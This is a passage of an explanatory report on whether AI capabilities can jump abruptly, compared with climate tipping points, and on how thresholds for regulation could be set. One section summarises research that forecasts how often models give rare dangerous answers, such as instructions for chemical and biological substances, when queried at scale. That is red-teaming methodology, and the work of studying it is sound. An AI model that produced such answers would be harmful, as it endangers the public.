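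This is good evidence for a jump caused by a change of method, but Epoch AI cannot isolate the cause because developers increased inference compute, used more post-training and introduced written reasoning within the same few months. The three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer and reward the model. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Tools may therefore be part of the explanation, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results on that measure.

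Post-training can also bring out an ability in models that had seemed too small for it. Wei and colleagues describe one team that found training on written instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only far larger ones. Shortly afterwards, another team got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. With a better method, a developer could have added the ability to a model it already had. A threshold based on training compute may miss such a change, because post-training can take little compute and inference compute does not count towards the threshold.

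Some apparent jumps are only gaps between releases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take a human programmer. Understanding AI lists its estimates for several leading models:

| Model | Release | Task length for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
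| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Most of the growth across these four models is steady and exponential, although viewed on their own they show a tenfold jump in task length and then two of about fourfold. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length doubles about every three and a half months for models from 2024 onwards, so a company that releases a model every seven months will show a fourfold increase each time while staying on the trend. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, with twice the task length of GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier. A company may also have seen gradual improvement in internal versions that it never released, in which case only outsiders experience a jump.

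### A faster trend or a break in it

A one-time jump in capabilities and a lasting increase in the pace of progress can produce the same gain over a year. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year. If a new model adds 10 points at once and growth then returns to its old pace, the index will be up 20 points after a year. It would also be up 20 points if there had been no jump and the pace had doubled. After two years, the gains would differ, with the index up 30 points in the first case and 40 in the second.

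A one-off jump uses up part of a threshold's safety margin without warning, but the time between later levels stays the same. If the trend speeds up instead, there is warning, but every preparation period becomes too short. In the gradual history of the break-in test, the developer needed a margin of about 20 points and had 30. At twice the pace, it would need 39.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of such a change. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on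 this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The size of the change is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

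Recent gains in AI capabilities may combine a sudden jump at Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills changed federal policy in April, with a faster pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well. The data include too few models, with error bars too wide, to show how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the faster pace.

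*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of compute to train Mythos, in which case the jump in capabilities could be temporary. It also wouldn't be abrupt in the climate scientists' sense, because a large increase in compute would explain the large gain. Anthropic's internal benchmarks may also exaggerate the gain.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that the trend may instead have sped up because Anthropic got its gains from reasoning training later than OpenAI. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the first, the industry's most advanced models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. METR also thinks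 factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it argues that AI is now the main cause, based on evidence that outsiders can't see.

The cause matters because a one-time improvement in method eventually runs out, whereas help from AI could grow as the models improve. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, works out what a doubled pace would require. Capability depends on training compute and better algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must be multiplying the labour by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Cotra guesses the multiple is around ten, because faster research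 also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

If each generation of models raises that multiple further, the pace keeps rising. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This requires no break in the trend. The score would pass through every level, but if a regulator needs 180 days to change a threshold, models could pass several levels in that time.

### Which kinds of jump are well supported

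Jumps in all-or-nothing scores are well established, and they are not mere artefacts when the harm is all-or-nothing too. Large steps between releases are equally well established and need no special theory to explain them. Reasoning models are strong evidence that a new method can raise several abilities at once and change the pace of later progress. Progress at Anthropic has likely been faster since late 2025, though how much faster is uncertain. A separate jump with Mythos is only plausible.

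There is real evidence that some abilities appear abruptly however they are scored, but it comes from small models, artificial tasks and school-style exams. None of these studies found a dangerous ability jumping in a frontier model while the skills it depends on did not improve. However, they were poorly placed to find one. Hardly any tested dangerous skills, and the models most likely to show such a jump first are unreleased, so few people outside the companies can examine them step by step.

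## Can a jump be predicted before it comes?

Researchers can sometimes tell that an abrupt change is coming, but they have had much less success predicting when. Climate scientists look for signs that a system is losing stability, while AI researchers mostly extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. One method has predicted abilities that the smaller models lacked entirely, but at most about a fourfold increase in training compute ahead, and only on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.

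### Critical slowing down

A stable system returns to its usual state after a small shock, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. As the system approaches a tipping point, the bowl gets shallower and the ball takes longer to roll back. Scientists call this slower recovery "critical slowing down". A slow system may not have recovered from one small shock, such as a storm or a cold winter, before the next one hits. Its fluctuations therefore grow larger and last longer, and scientists can measure both changes without knowing where the tipping point is.

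Let *k* be the recovery rate, so that a small disturbance shrinks to e^(−*k*) of its original size after a year. If the average strength of the shocks stays the same, the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/*k*. The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one year's value and the next, is e^(−*k*). If *k* falls from 1 to 0.1 per year, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, the variance grows tenfold, and the time it takes for half of a disturbance to fade increases from about eight months to seven years.

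Most of this signal comes late. In the simplest mathematical model of a tipping point, the saddle-node bifurcation, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. The variance has risen by only 41 percent at the halfway point, and it reaches ten times its starting value only when 1 percent of the distance is left.

Detecting a small rise in variance takes a long record. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found the signals in a detailed climate model up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* notes that real climate records are often too short or have gaps.

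### Dating an Atlantic collapse

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004, so *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses the surface temperature of part of the North Atlantic since 1870, adjusted for global warming, as a proxy. The paper calculates the variance and autocorrelation of this temperature record over 50-year windows. Both left the range of natural variation around 1970.

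They also estimated when the circulation would collapse. They assumed that it had been moving towards a saddle-node tipping point at a steady rate since 1924, and extended that movement into the future. Their best estimate is 2065, with a 95 percent range of 2037 to 2109. Many people know an older range, 2025 to 2095, which ScienceBlog reported. The range changed when the two researchers fixed a coding error, which moved the estimate by eight years (*Author Correction*, 2025).

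The same work shows how narrow the useful period for a warning can be. In its estimates for the Atlantic circulation, a 50-year record reveals the rise in variance only after the circulation has covered a little over half the distance to the tipping point. After about 85 percent, the average wait for a random shock to tip it early is shorter than the 50 years of data needed to measure the signal.

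Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the same statistical method to other temperature records and other proxies for the circulation. The estimated dates of collapse ranged from this century to beyond 4700. When they allowed for the full uncertainty in the observations, the range was "2050 to infinity". ScienceBlog reported it as 2050 to 8065, which leaves out the cases in which the method found no collapse.

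They also tested for false alarms, using artificial data from a system with no tipping point. The Ditlevsens' method gave a date for its collapse every time. A simpler method, which extends the trend in autocorrelation, gave a date about three-quarters of the time. Both methods assume that a tipping point exists and estimate only when the system will reach it.

This objection to the date is convincing because the range of 2037 to 2109 covers only the error within one model and one set of data. The Ditlevsens acknowledge that their result depends on the model being approximately correct. With a different adjustment for global warming, their best estimate moves to 2123. But Ben-Yami and colleagues report that the warning signal itself, the loss of stability, remains significant after allowing for the same problems in the data. Global Tipping Points (2023) likewise notes that scientists might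 detect an approaching tipping point without being able to predict when the system will reach it.

Other scientists have looked for signals in the physics of the Atlantic circulation. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulated a collapse and found that the statistical signals depended on the years analysed. It proposed tracking the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reaches a minimum before the collapse. In a simulation from *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream moved 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed.

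Signals like these are only as good as the models behind them, and the models differ on whether the Atlantic circulation can collapse. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions, and the circulation weakened in all of them but did not collapse completely in any. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) asks whether scientists know enough to anticipate any large irreversible change in the climate, partly because the forecasts assume a saddle-node bifurcation.

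### Smoother scores

An AI developer has a series of separate models, each usually trained with more compute than the last, rather than a century of observations of a single system. It can try to predict the next model's score by extending the trend in earlier scores. If jumps come largely from all-or-nothing scoring, giving partial credit should make the prediction easier.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability models give the wrong options. They took five families of models, including copies saved partway through training, and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. When they scored models on a set of science questions by the probability given to the correct answer out of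 all possible text, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they measured that probability only relative to the other options, the share of questions fell to 40 percent. Marking answers right or wrong lowered the share further, and using the Brier score, a smooth metric, did not restore it.

To predict whether a model will choose the correct answer, a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as to the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 1 percent, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the same two answers 4 and 6 percent. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, in line with the trend, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues think it may be possible to predict the probabilities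 of the wrong answers too.

A smoother score also can't show progress that hasn't happened yet. In the invented history with a jump, the developer's models scored 2, 3, 2 and 4 percent on the ten-step break-in test before the jump to 61. If the steps are independent and equally hard, those four scores correspond to an accuracy of about 68, 70, 68 and 72 percent on each step. A straight line through these accuracies predicts about 72 percent for the next model, or a test score of about 4 percent. The actual score of 61 corresponds to about 95 percent on each step, so scoring each step separately would have given the developer no warning.

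### Fine-tuning a smaller model

Performance can be extrapolated much further once an ability has begun to appear. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has predicted performance in such cases across a thousandfold increase in compute. The paper addresses the harder problem of predicting when models that still perform at chance level will begin to improve.

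Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more training examples make it appear in weaker models still. Researchers used this finding to predict jumps. They fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, *D*, and recorded the pre-training loss *E* at which the ability began. The results fitted the formula *E* = *a*(log *D*)^*b* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. To predict when a model without fine-tuning would acquire the ability, they set *D* to the handful of examples in a normal prompt and calculated *E*.

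They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of freely available models. They fitted the formula using only versions with 3 billion parameters, which performed at or near chance, and checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the prediction fell within 0.1 units of the true loss. They then withheld the most advanced of the small models to see how early the method would have worked. The last column of the table converts their results into time, assuming that a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year.

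| Test | Notice in training compute | Notice in months |
|---|---|---|
| Examination questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times | 12.6 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 11.8 |
| Grammar judgements (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 7.2 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 5.6 |

A developer that needs six months to build protections would have enough time on three of the four tests and slightly too little on the fourth. The actual warning time would be shorter, because better algorithms and post-training also make abilities appear sooner.

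The predictions failed when Snell and colleagues used weaker models than these. On the mathematics problems, one prediction also missed narrowly between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. They did not measure false alarms. They chose all four tests because larger models already had the abilities, and their formula assumes that the ability will appear at some point, much as the Atlantic method assumes a collapse. An experiment like Ben-Yami's would apply the formula to a skill that larger models never learn.

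Their most ambitious forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that models would begin to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast.

The models in these tests were also far from the frontier. The first one to do better than chance on the examination questions took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, 0.5% of the EU's threshold. To forecast a dangerous skill, a developer would need a few hundred worked examples of it for fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills.

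They also do not know why their method works. Fine-tuning may speed up learning that would otherwise have come later, or it may bring out an ability that the small model already has. In the second case, the result is more a measurement of the elicitation gap than a forecast, and anyone who can fine-tune the small model could use the ability now.

### Predicting one score from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the results of 77 existing models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, without training any new models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so three measures, each combining the benchmark scores, accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent. Within each family, this measure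 rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained more ability from the same compute than others.

They then modelled each harder skill as an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−*P*)), where *P* is a weighted sum of the three measures plus a constant. An S-curve stays nearly flat, climbs steeply and flattens again, so it can look like a jump to anyone who tests only a few models. They fitted the curves mainly to 47 weaker models, none trained with more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and used them to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents from the results of weaker models.

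Their check against later models is unusually strong evidence in this field. They published their formulas in May 2024 and by September had 20 new models to test them on. The predictions held up, even for Llama 3.1-405B, which has 58 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model that set the compute limit for most of the fits.

The method gives less advance notice than the 58-fold increase in scale suggests, because Ruan and colleagues predicted a new model's performance on a task from its own scores on standard benchmarks, which are available only after the model is trained. A developer that wanted earlier notice would first have to predict those scores from the planned compute. Ruan and colleagues did much worse when they tried to predict task performance directly from compute across model families. Fitting the curve also requires some models that already score slightly above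 chance, so the method offers little help with a skill that no model has begun to show.

The method is better suited to judging whether a finished model probably has a particular skill, given its other results, and one EU proposal would base a legal test on it. The main risk in using it this way is that the relation between scores changes. All the models in the study predate reasoning models, which sped up progress on most but not all of Epoch AI's measures. A curve fitted to earlier models could underestimate the skills that reasoning training improved most.

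### Rare behaviours in a finished model

Some jumps happen after release, when a model goes from thousands of test queries to billions of real ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it 99 percent of the time. A service that handles a million queries a day will produce about ten such answers daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from a small test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it did not do so on the first try. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. In their formula, the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of queries.

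Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros in the number of attempts has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in ten.

They tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, with queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. A more realistic test checked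 whether full answers contained a key piece of information. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

Across all their experiments, Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. But their method forecasts only how an existing model will behave over more queries, so it gives no warning of what the next model will be able to do with more training compute. They also assume that real queries resemble the test queries, which would not hold if attackers changed their approach after each failure or users found new uses for the model.

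A developer could measure the same probabilities in each new generation of models and watch for a rise before any test produced a dangerous answer. The experiments provide no evidence on how much notice that would give.

### Signals inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings while it trains. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 analysis of 34 transformers. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict what came next. At the same time, these models formed induction heads, small circuits that find what followed a word the first time it appeared and predict the same when the word appears again.

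Before this jump, the models formed simpler circuits that link each word to the one before it, and the induction heads then formed on top of them. A developer that knew this sequence could treat the simpler circuits as a warning. But researchers worked out the sequence by studying models that had already made the change, and nobody has identified the comparable components of the ability to break into a network or design a pathogen. The change also comes very early in training, since 5 billion tokens is well under 1 percent of the trillions that developers now use to train even small models.

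Kendiukhov argues that monitoring of this kind could let developers intervene before a dangerous ability forms, but gives no figure for how much notice it would provide. One common tool is the probe, a small program that researchers train to detect a particular kind of information inside a model. Probes are likely to produce false alarms because a probe can find information that the model never uses, or learn the task itself, so that researchers mistake its ability for the model's.

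This evidence shows that some networks change abruptly and that certain circuits form before others, but none of it demonstrates critical slowing down in AI training, where a network would recover more slowly from small disturbances as a jump approaches. To test for that, researchers could make small random changes to a network's parameters at intervals during training and time how long its loss takes to recover. The recovery time would have to lengthen before jumps and stay about the same in runs without one.

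The climate method may not transfer easily to AI training. It assumes that a system stays close to a resting state while conditions slowly change, whereas training keeps moving a network towards a lower loss. Developers also vary the size of the training steps during a run, which changes the fluctuations whether or not a jump is coming. Ben-Yami and colleagues found that two of the three dating methods they tested gave misleading results when the noise changed in a similar way.

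Each generation of a model usually comes from a new training run, so the developer has no single network whose recovery it could follow from month 0 to month 24. A reliable signal would appear only during the final run, perhaps weeks before the 61 percent score. The developer could still stop the run, but otherwise it would not have time to finish six months of work on protections.

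## How are limits set for climate tipping points that nobody can locate?

Climate scientists do not know how much warming would make the Atlantic circulation collapse, and they cannot yet use warning signals to predict when it might happen. Some set limits anyway, by estimating the range in which the tipping point could lie and placing the limit at the lower end. Governments have instead negotiated round numbers, 1.5 and 2 °C of warming.

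### Tipping elements and their ranges

Timothy Lenton and colleagues' *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008) formally defines a tipping element as a part of the climate system, at least as large as a subcontinent, that a small change can switch into a qualitatively different state. A small step past the critical value of a control variable, such as global temperature, eventually produces a large change in a feature such as the volume of an ice sheet.

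The 2008 paper added conditions to keep its list of tipping points relevant to policy. Decisions made within about 100 years must be able to determine whether the system passes its critical value, the change must appear within about 1,000 years, and a significant number of people must care about the outcome. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the definition was political from the start. The 2008 paper admitted that few tipping points were convincingly established, and justified the review by citing growing political demand for binding temperature targets.

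David Armstrong McKay and colleagues revised the list of climate tipping elements in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022). They reviewed the evidence for 16 elements and gave each a lowest, best and highest estimate of the warming that would tip it.

| | Greenland ice sheet | Atlantic overturning circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Range in 2008 | 1 to 2 °C | 3 to 5 °C |
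| Range in 2022 | 0.8 to 3.0 °C | 1.4 to 8.0 °C |
| Best estimate in 2022 | 1.5 °C | 4.0 °C |
| Time the change would take | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) | 50 years (15 to 300) |

Between the 2008 and 2022 estimates, Greenland's range more than doubled in width and the Atlantic's more than tripled. The 2008 figures measure warming from the late twentieth century and the 2022 figures from before industrialisation, but this difference of roughly half a degree shifts the ranges without changing their width. A government that waits for experts to narrow their estimates could therefore wait a long time.

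Van Westen (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty to limited evidence from past climates, few simulated collapses and biases in the models, all of which more research could address.

Tipping points are also hard to locate because people look for a single number where there isn't one. The Amazon's stability depends on temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and the extent of deforestation, so its threshold is a surface in several dimensions (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*). The forest may survive the loss of half its trees under some conditions but collapse after losing a fifth under others. A level of deforestation that is safe today can become dangerous as the climate warms.

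Chance may also affect whether a system tips. Kopp and colleagues report that in at least some climate models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs but not in others, even though greenhouse gases follow the same path. If the real ocean behaves this way, there is no critical temperature for research to find, only a probability of collapse that changes with warming.

### From a range to a boundary

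The planetary boundaries method turns such a range into a limit. Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced it in *A safe operating space for humanity* (2009), which covers nine processes, including climate change, ocean acidification and the loss of species. For seven of them, they chose a control variable, estimated a zone of uncertainty, and placed the boundary at the safer end of that zone. They left the boundaries for chemical pollution and aerosols (fine particles in the air) to be determined later.

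For climate change, the paper's main control variable was the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which scientists can measure precisely and people can influence through their emissions. It was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation and 387 ppm when the paper appeared. Because carbon dioxide is not the only cause of warming, the paper set a second boundary for the total extra heating from all human influences, in watts per square metre.

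Rockström and his co-authors put the zone of uncertainty at 350 to 550 ppm of carbon dioxide, partly because the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. A return to that range could eventually melt the large ice sheets. They also worried that most climate models left out slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, which might double the long-run warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide. Ice was already disappearing at 387 ppm. For these reasons, they set the boundary at 350 ppm, the bottom of the zone.

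A rough conversion to temperature shows how cautious this is. If each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, a common central estimate, long-run warming at concentration *C* is 3 × log₂(*C*/280) °C.

| Carbon dioxide | Long-run warming | Place in the method |
|---|---|---|
| 350 ppm | 1.0 °C | The boundary |
| 396 ppm | 1.5 °C | Inside the zone |
| 444 ppm | 2.0 °C | Inside the zone |
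| 550 ppm | 2.9 °C | Top of the zone in 2009 |

The 1.0 °C boundary is well below the lowest estimate of the warming that would tip the Atlantic circulation, but slightly above the lowest estimate for Greenland. To be below every tipping element's estimated range, a single limit for the whole climate would have to be below the lowest estimate for the most sensitive element.

The boundary depends only on the lower end of the zone, so evidence against the highest estimates does not change it. A 2015 update by Will Steffen and colleagues cut the top of the zone from 550 to 450 ppm and left the boundary at 350. Katherine Richardson and colleagues kept both figures in 2023, in the first update to give all nine processes a boundary. The *Planetary Health Check 2025*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, put the concentration at 423 ppm, almost three-quarters of the way through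 the zone, and counted seven of the nine boundaries as crossed.

The method still requires judgement. Somebody has to choose how implausible an estimate must be before it falls outside the zone, and the limit depends on that choice. Rockström and his co-authors acknowledged this and described their approach as conservative and risk-averse. Several of the nine processes have no known global tipping point, so their boundaries mark a level where scientists think the risks become serious.

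The atmosphere passed 350 ppm in about 1988, two decades before the paper proposed it as a limit, so the limit has never served as an advance warning. In practice, it is a level to return to. An AI trigger, by contrast, has to start duties before the danger arrives.

### The negotiated targets

The 2015 Paris Agreement commits governments to hold long-term warming well below 2 °C and, if possible, below 1.5 °C. No climate treaty contains the 350 ppm boundary. Kopp and colleagues say that concern about tipping points probably influenced the Paris limits, but that governments chose them largely because of evidence of economic harm and for social reasons, such as protecting the most vulnerable countries.

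Both targets are too high by the logic of planetary boundaries. The lower one matches the best estimate of Greenland's tipping point and is slightly above the lowest estimate for the Atlantic circulation. But nearly every government accepted the targets, and a looser limit that governments try to meet gives more protection than a cautious one that none of them adopts.

A negotiated limit can cause problems when people mistake it for a physical threshold. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that even participants in the climate negotiations often confused the two, and phrases such as "the 1.5 °C tipping point" appear in newspapers and scientific papers. 2024 was the first calendar year with warming above 1.5 °C. That did not breach the Paris goal, which concerns long-term averages, and nothing in the climate system changed state at that temperature. Kopp and colleagues fear that people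 who expected a catastrophe at 1.5 °C will trust the next warning less.

### What the 2025 report asks governments to do

Scientists who study tipping points have urged governments to treat them as a separate problem from gradual warming. Milkoreit and Willcock (2025) argue in *Governance of Earth system tipping points*, a section of that year's Global Tipping Points Report, that faster progress on existing climate policies will not be enough. They list five systems that may already tip at the current level of warming, including the Greenland ice sheet and warm-water coral reefs, and five more that come into danger at 1.5 °C.

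Their framework divides the work into three phases. Before a system tips, governments concentrate on prevention, but also monitor the system and plan for failure. Once it has tipped, preventing that change no longer makes sense, so they shift to disaster response, adaptation and compensation for losses. When the system settles into its new state, societies have to adjust to it. Different systems can be in different phases at once, so a government might be managing the loss of coral reefs while still trying to save the Amazon.

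To prevent tipping, Global Tipping Points' *Governance* recommends the deepest emission cuts this decade and next, and a peak temperature as close to 1.5 °C as possible. The time above that level should also be short, because a brief crossing need not tip a slow system (Ritchie, 2025). The report also proposes a network of monitoring and response facilities, each responsible for a single tipping element.

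Milkoreit and Willcock argue that uncertainty about the thresholds strengthens the case for precaution, and that severity should count for more than likelihood in deciding when to act. The argument is sound for limits well below the best estimate. If the Atlantic threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 3 and 5 °C, 2 °C of warming carries no risk of crossing it. If the range is instead 1.4 to 8 °C, the risk at 2 °C is about 9 percent. But at 5 °C, the wider range lowers the risk from 100 percent to about 55 percent. Uncertainty therefore supports a low limit, but once warming is far into the range, it also gives people reason to hope that they are still safe.

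### Do tipping points confuse policy?

Kopp and colleagues object to the tipping-point framing because, they say, it groups together changes that have little in common. The loss of an ice sheet reinforces itself but takes centuries or longer, while Arctic summer sea ice, an early candidate, shrinks roughly in proportion to the warming. Others have stretched the term to cover migration, electric cars and food waste. In 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences.

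They also doubt that tipping points motivate anyone. Democracies tend to act after a visible crisis, such as a flood, but a tipping point may pass without anybody noticing. As Robert Kopp told Grist, no one will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. The paper acknowledges that direct evidence on motivation is thin. One experiment described warming to some people as gradual and to others as having tipping points, and found no significant difference in how controllable the two groups thought climate change was. That suggests the framing adds little, but it doesn't show that it does harm.

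Their argument about targets is stronger. If scientists knew that the ice sheets would be beyond saving at exactly 1.50 °C, governments might be right to go to extreme lengths to stop warming at 1.49 °C, even spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. But the threshold is somewhere between 1.4 and 8 °C, so no particular temperature creates such an emergency. They say a tipping point is useful for governance only if someone can specify what each institution would do if, and only if, it knew the crossing was near. For most climate tipping points, the only options beyond cutting emissions faster are untested forms of geoengineering.

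The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023) argues that a deadline of "only seven years" makes any technology that needs longer to mature look pointless, although a measure that removes the last emissions in 2050 may be just as valuable as one that works now. The essay describes climate risk as increasing with each increment of warming.

Lenton replied, also in Grist, that tipping points are real and well established, that the paper misrepresented his group's efforts to define them, and that in his experience the idea helps people understand the risk. Abrams and colleagues, including Lenton, have since answered the charge of vagueness in more detail. They reserve the term for changes that have a threshold, reinforce themselves, and do not reverse on their own when the pressure eases. Gradual warming does not meet this definition, and Arctic sea ice may not either.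 They concede that a single fixed threshold is an oversimplification, and argue that not knowing where the thresholds lie makes early action more prudent.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kopp's group wants policymakers to plan for severe outcomes whose likelihood is unknown, and Scientific American reported that the group still sees a use for the term "tipping point" if scientists are clear about definitions and uncertainties. Their criticism is convincing against anyone who presents a threshold as known. It is much weaker against a boundary set at the lower end of an openly stated range, because that boundary does not depend on knowing where the threshold is, or even on there being only one.

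### Where the comparison with AI fails

*To tip or not to tip* (Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) proposes a test that separates tipping from other abrupt changes, since a sudden shift may be only an ordinary response to sudden pressure. The test uses records of the system and of the pressure on it. The system has not tipped if its changes can be explained by a linear model, in which the response is proportional to the pressure apart from some delay. If the linear model fails, the researcher still has to show that the change persisted and that a self-amplifying feedback drove it.

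Most of the well-supported AI jumps seem to be responses to something developers did. Reasoning models arrived because developers changed how they trained and ran their models, and Anthropic may have used an unusual amount of compute for Mythos. The score on the all-or-nothing break-in test rises out of proportion to the underlying skill, but no feedback drives the rise.

Carbon dioxide mixes into the same atmosphere wherever it is emitted, so one concentration describes the pressure on both the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic circulation. AI has no such shared measure, because each model has its own training compute and test scores, and these don't fall when another company holds back.

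The speed of change matters most for setting limits. At a rise of 2.5 ppm a year, close to the recent pace, carbon dioxide takes 40 years to go from 350 to 450 ppm, so a limit at the lower end leaves decades to act before the upper end is reached. Suppose experts believed the danger point on the break-in test lay between 30 and 70 percent. The planetary boundaries method would put the trigger at 30 percent. A developer whose score went from 4 to 61 percent with a single new model would pass the trigger and most of the range at once.

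The method therefore needs a control variable that moves in small steps. AI regulators have an advantage over climate negotiators here, because a developer decides how much compute to use before each training run. The developer can increase compute by a smaller amount, test the result and stop. But a small increase in compute can still produce a large jump in capability, especially when the training method changes at the same time.

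*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, suggests that advanced AI may be easier to govern than climate change because it involves a handful of leading companies and perhaps one or two dozen states that matter, rather than billions of emitters. But the essay also points out that people expect large benefits from AI, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody promised from fossil fuels. This makes restraint harder to argue for.

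### Lessons that carry over

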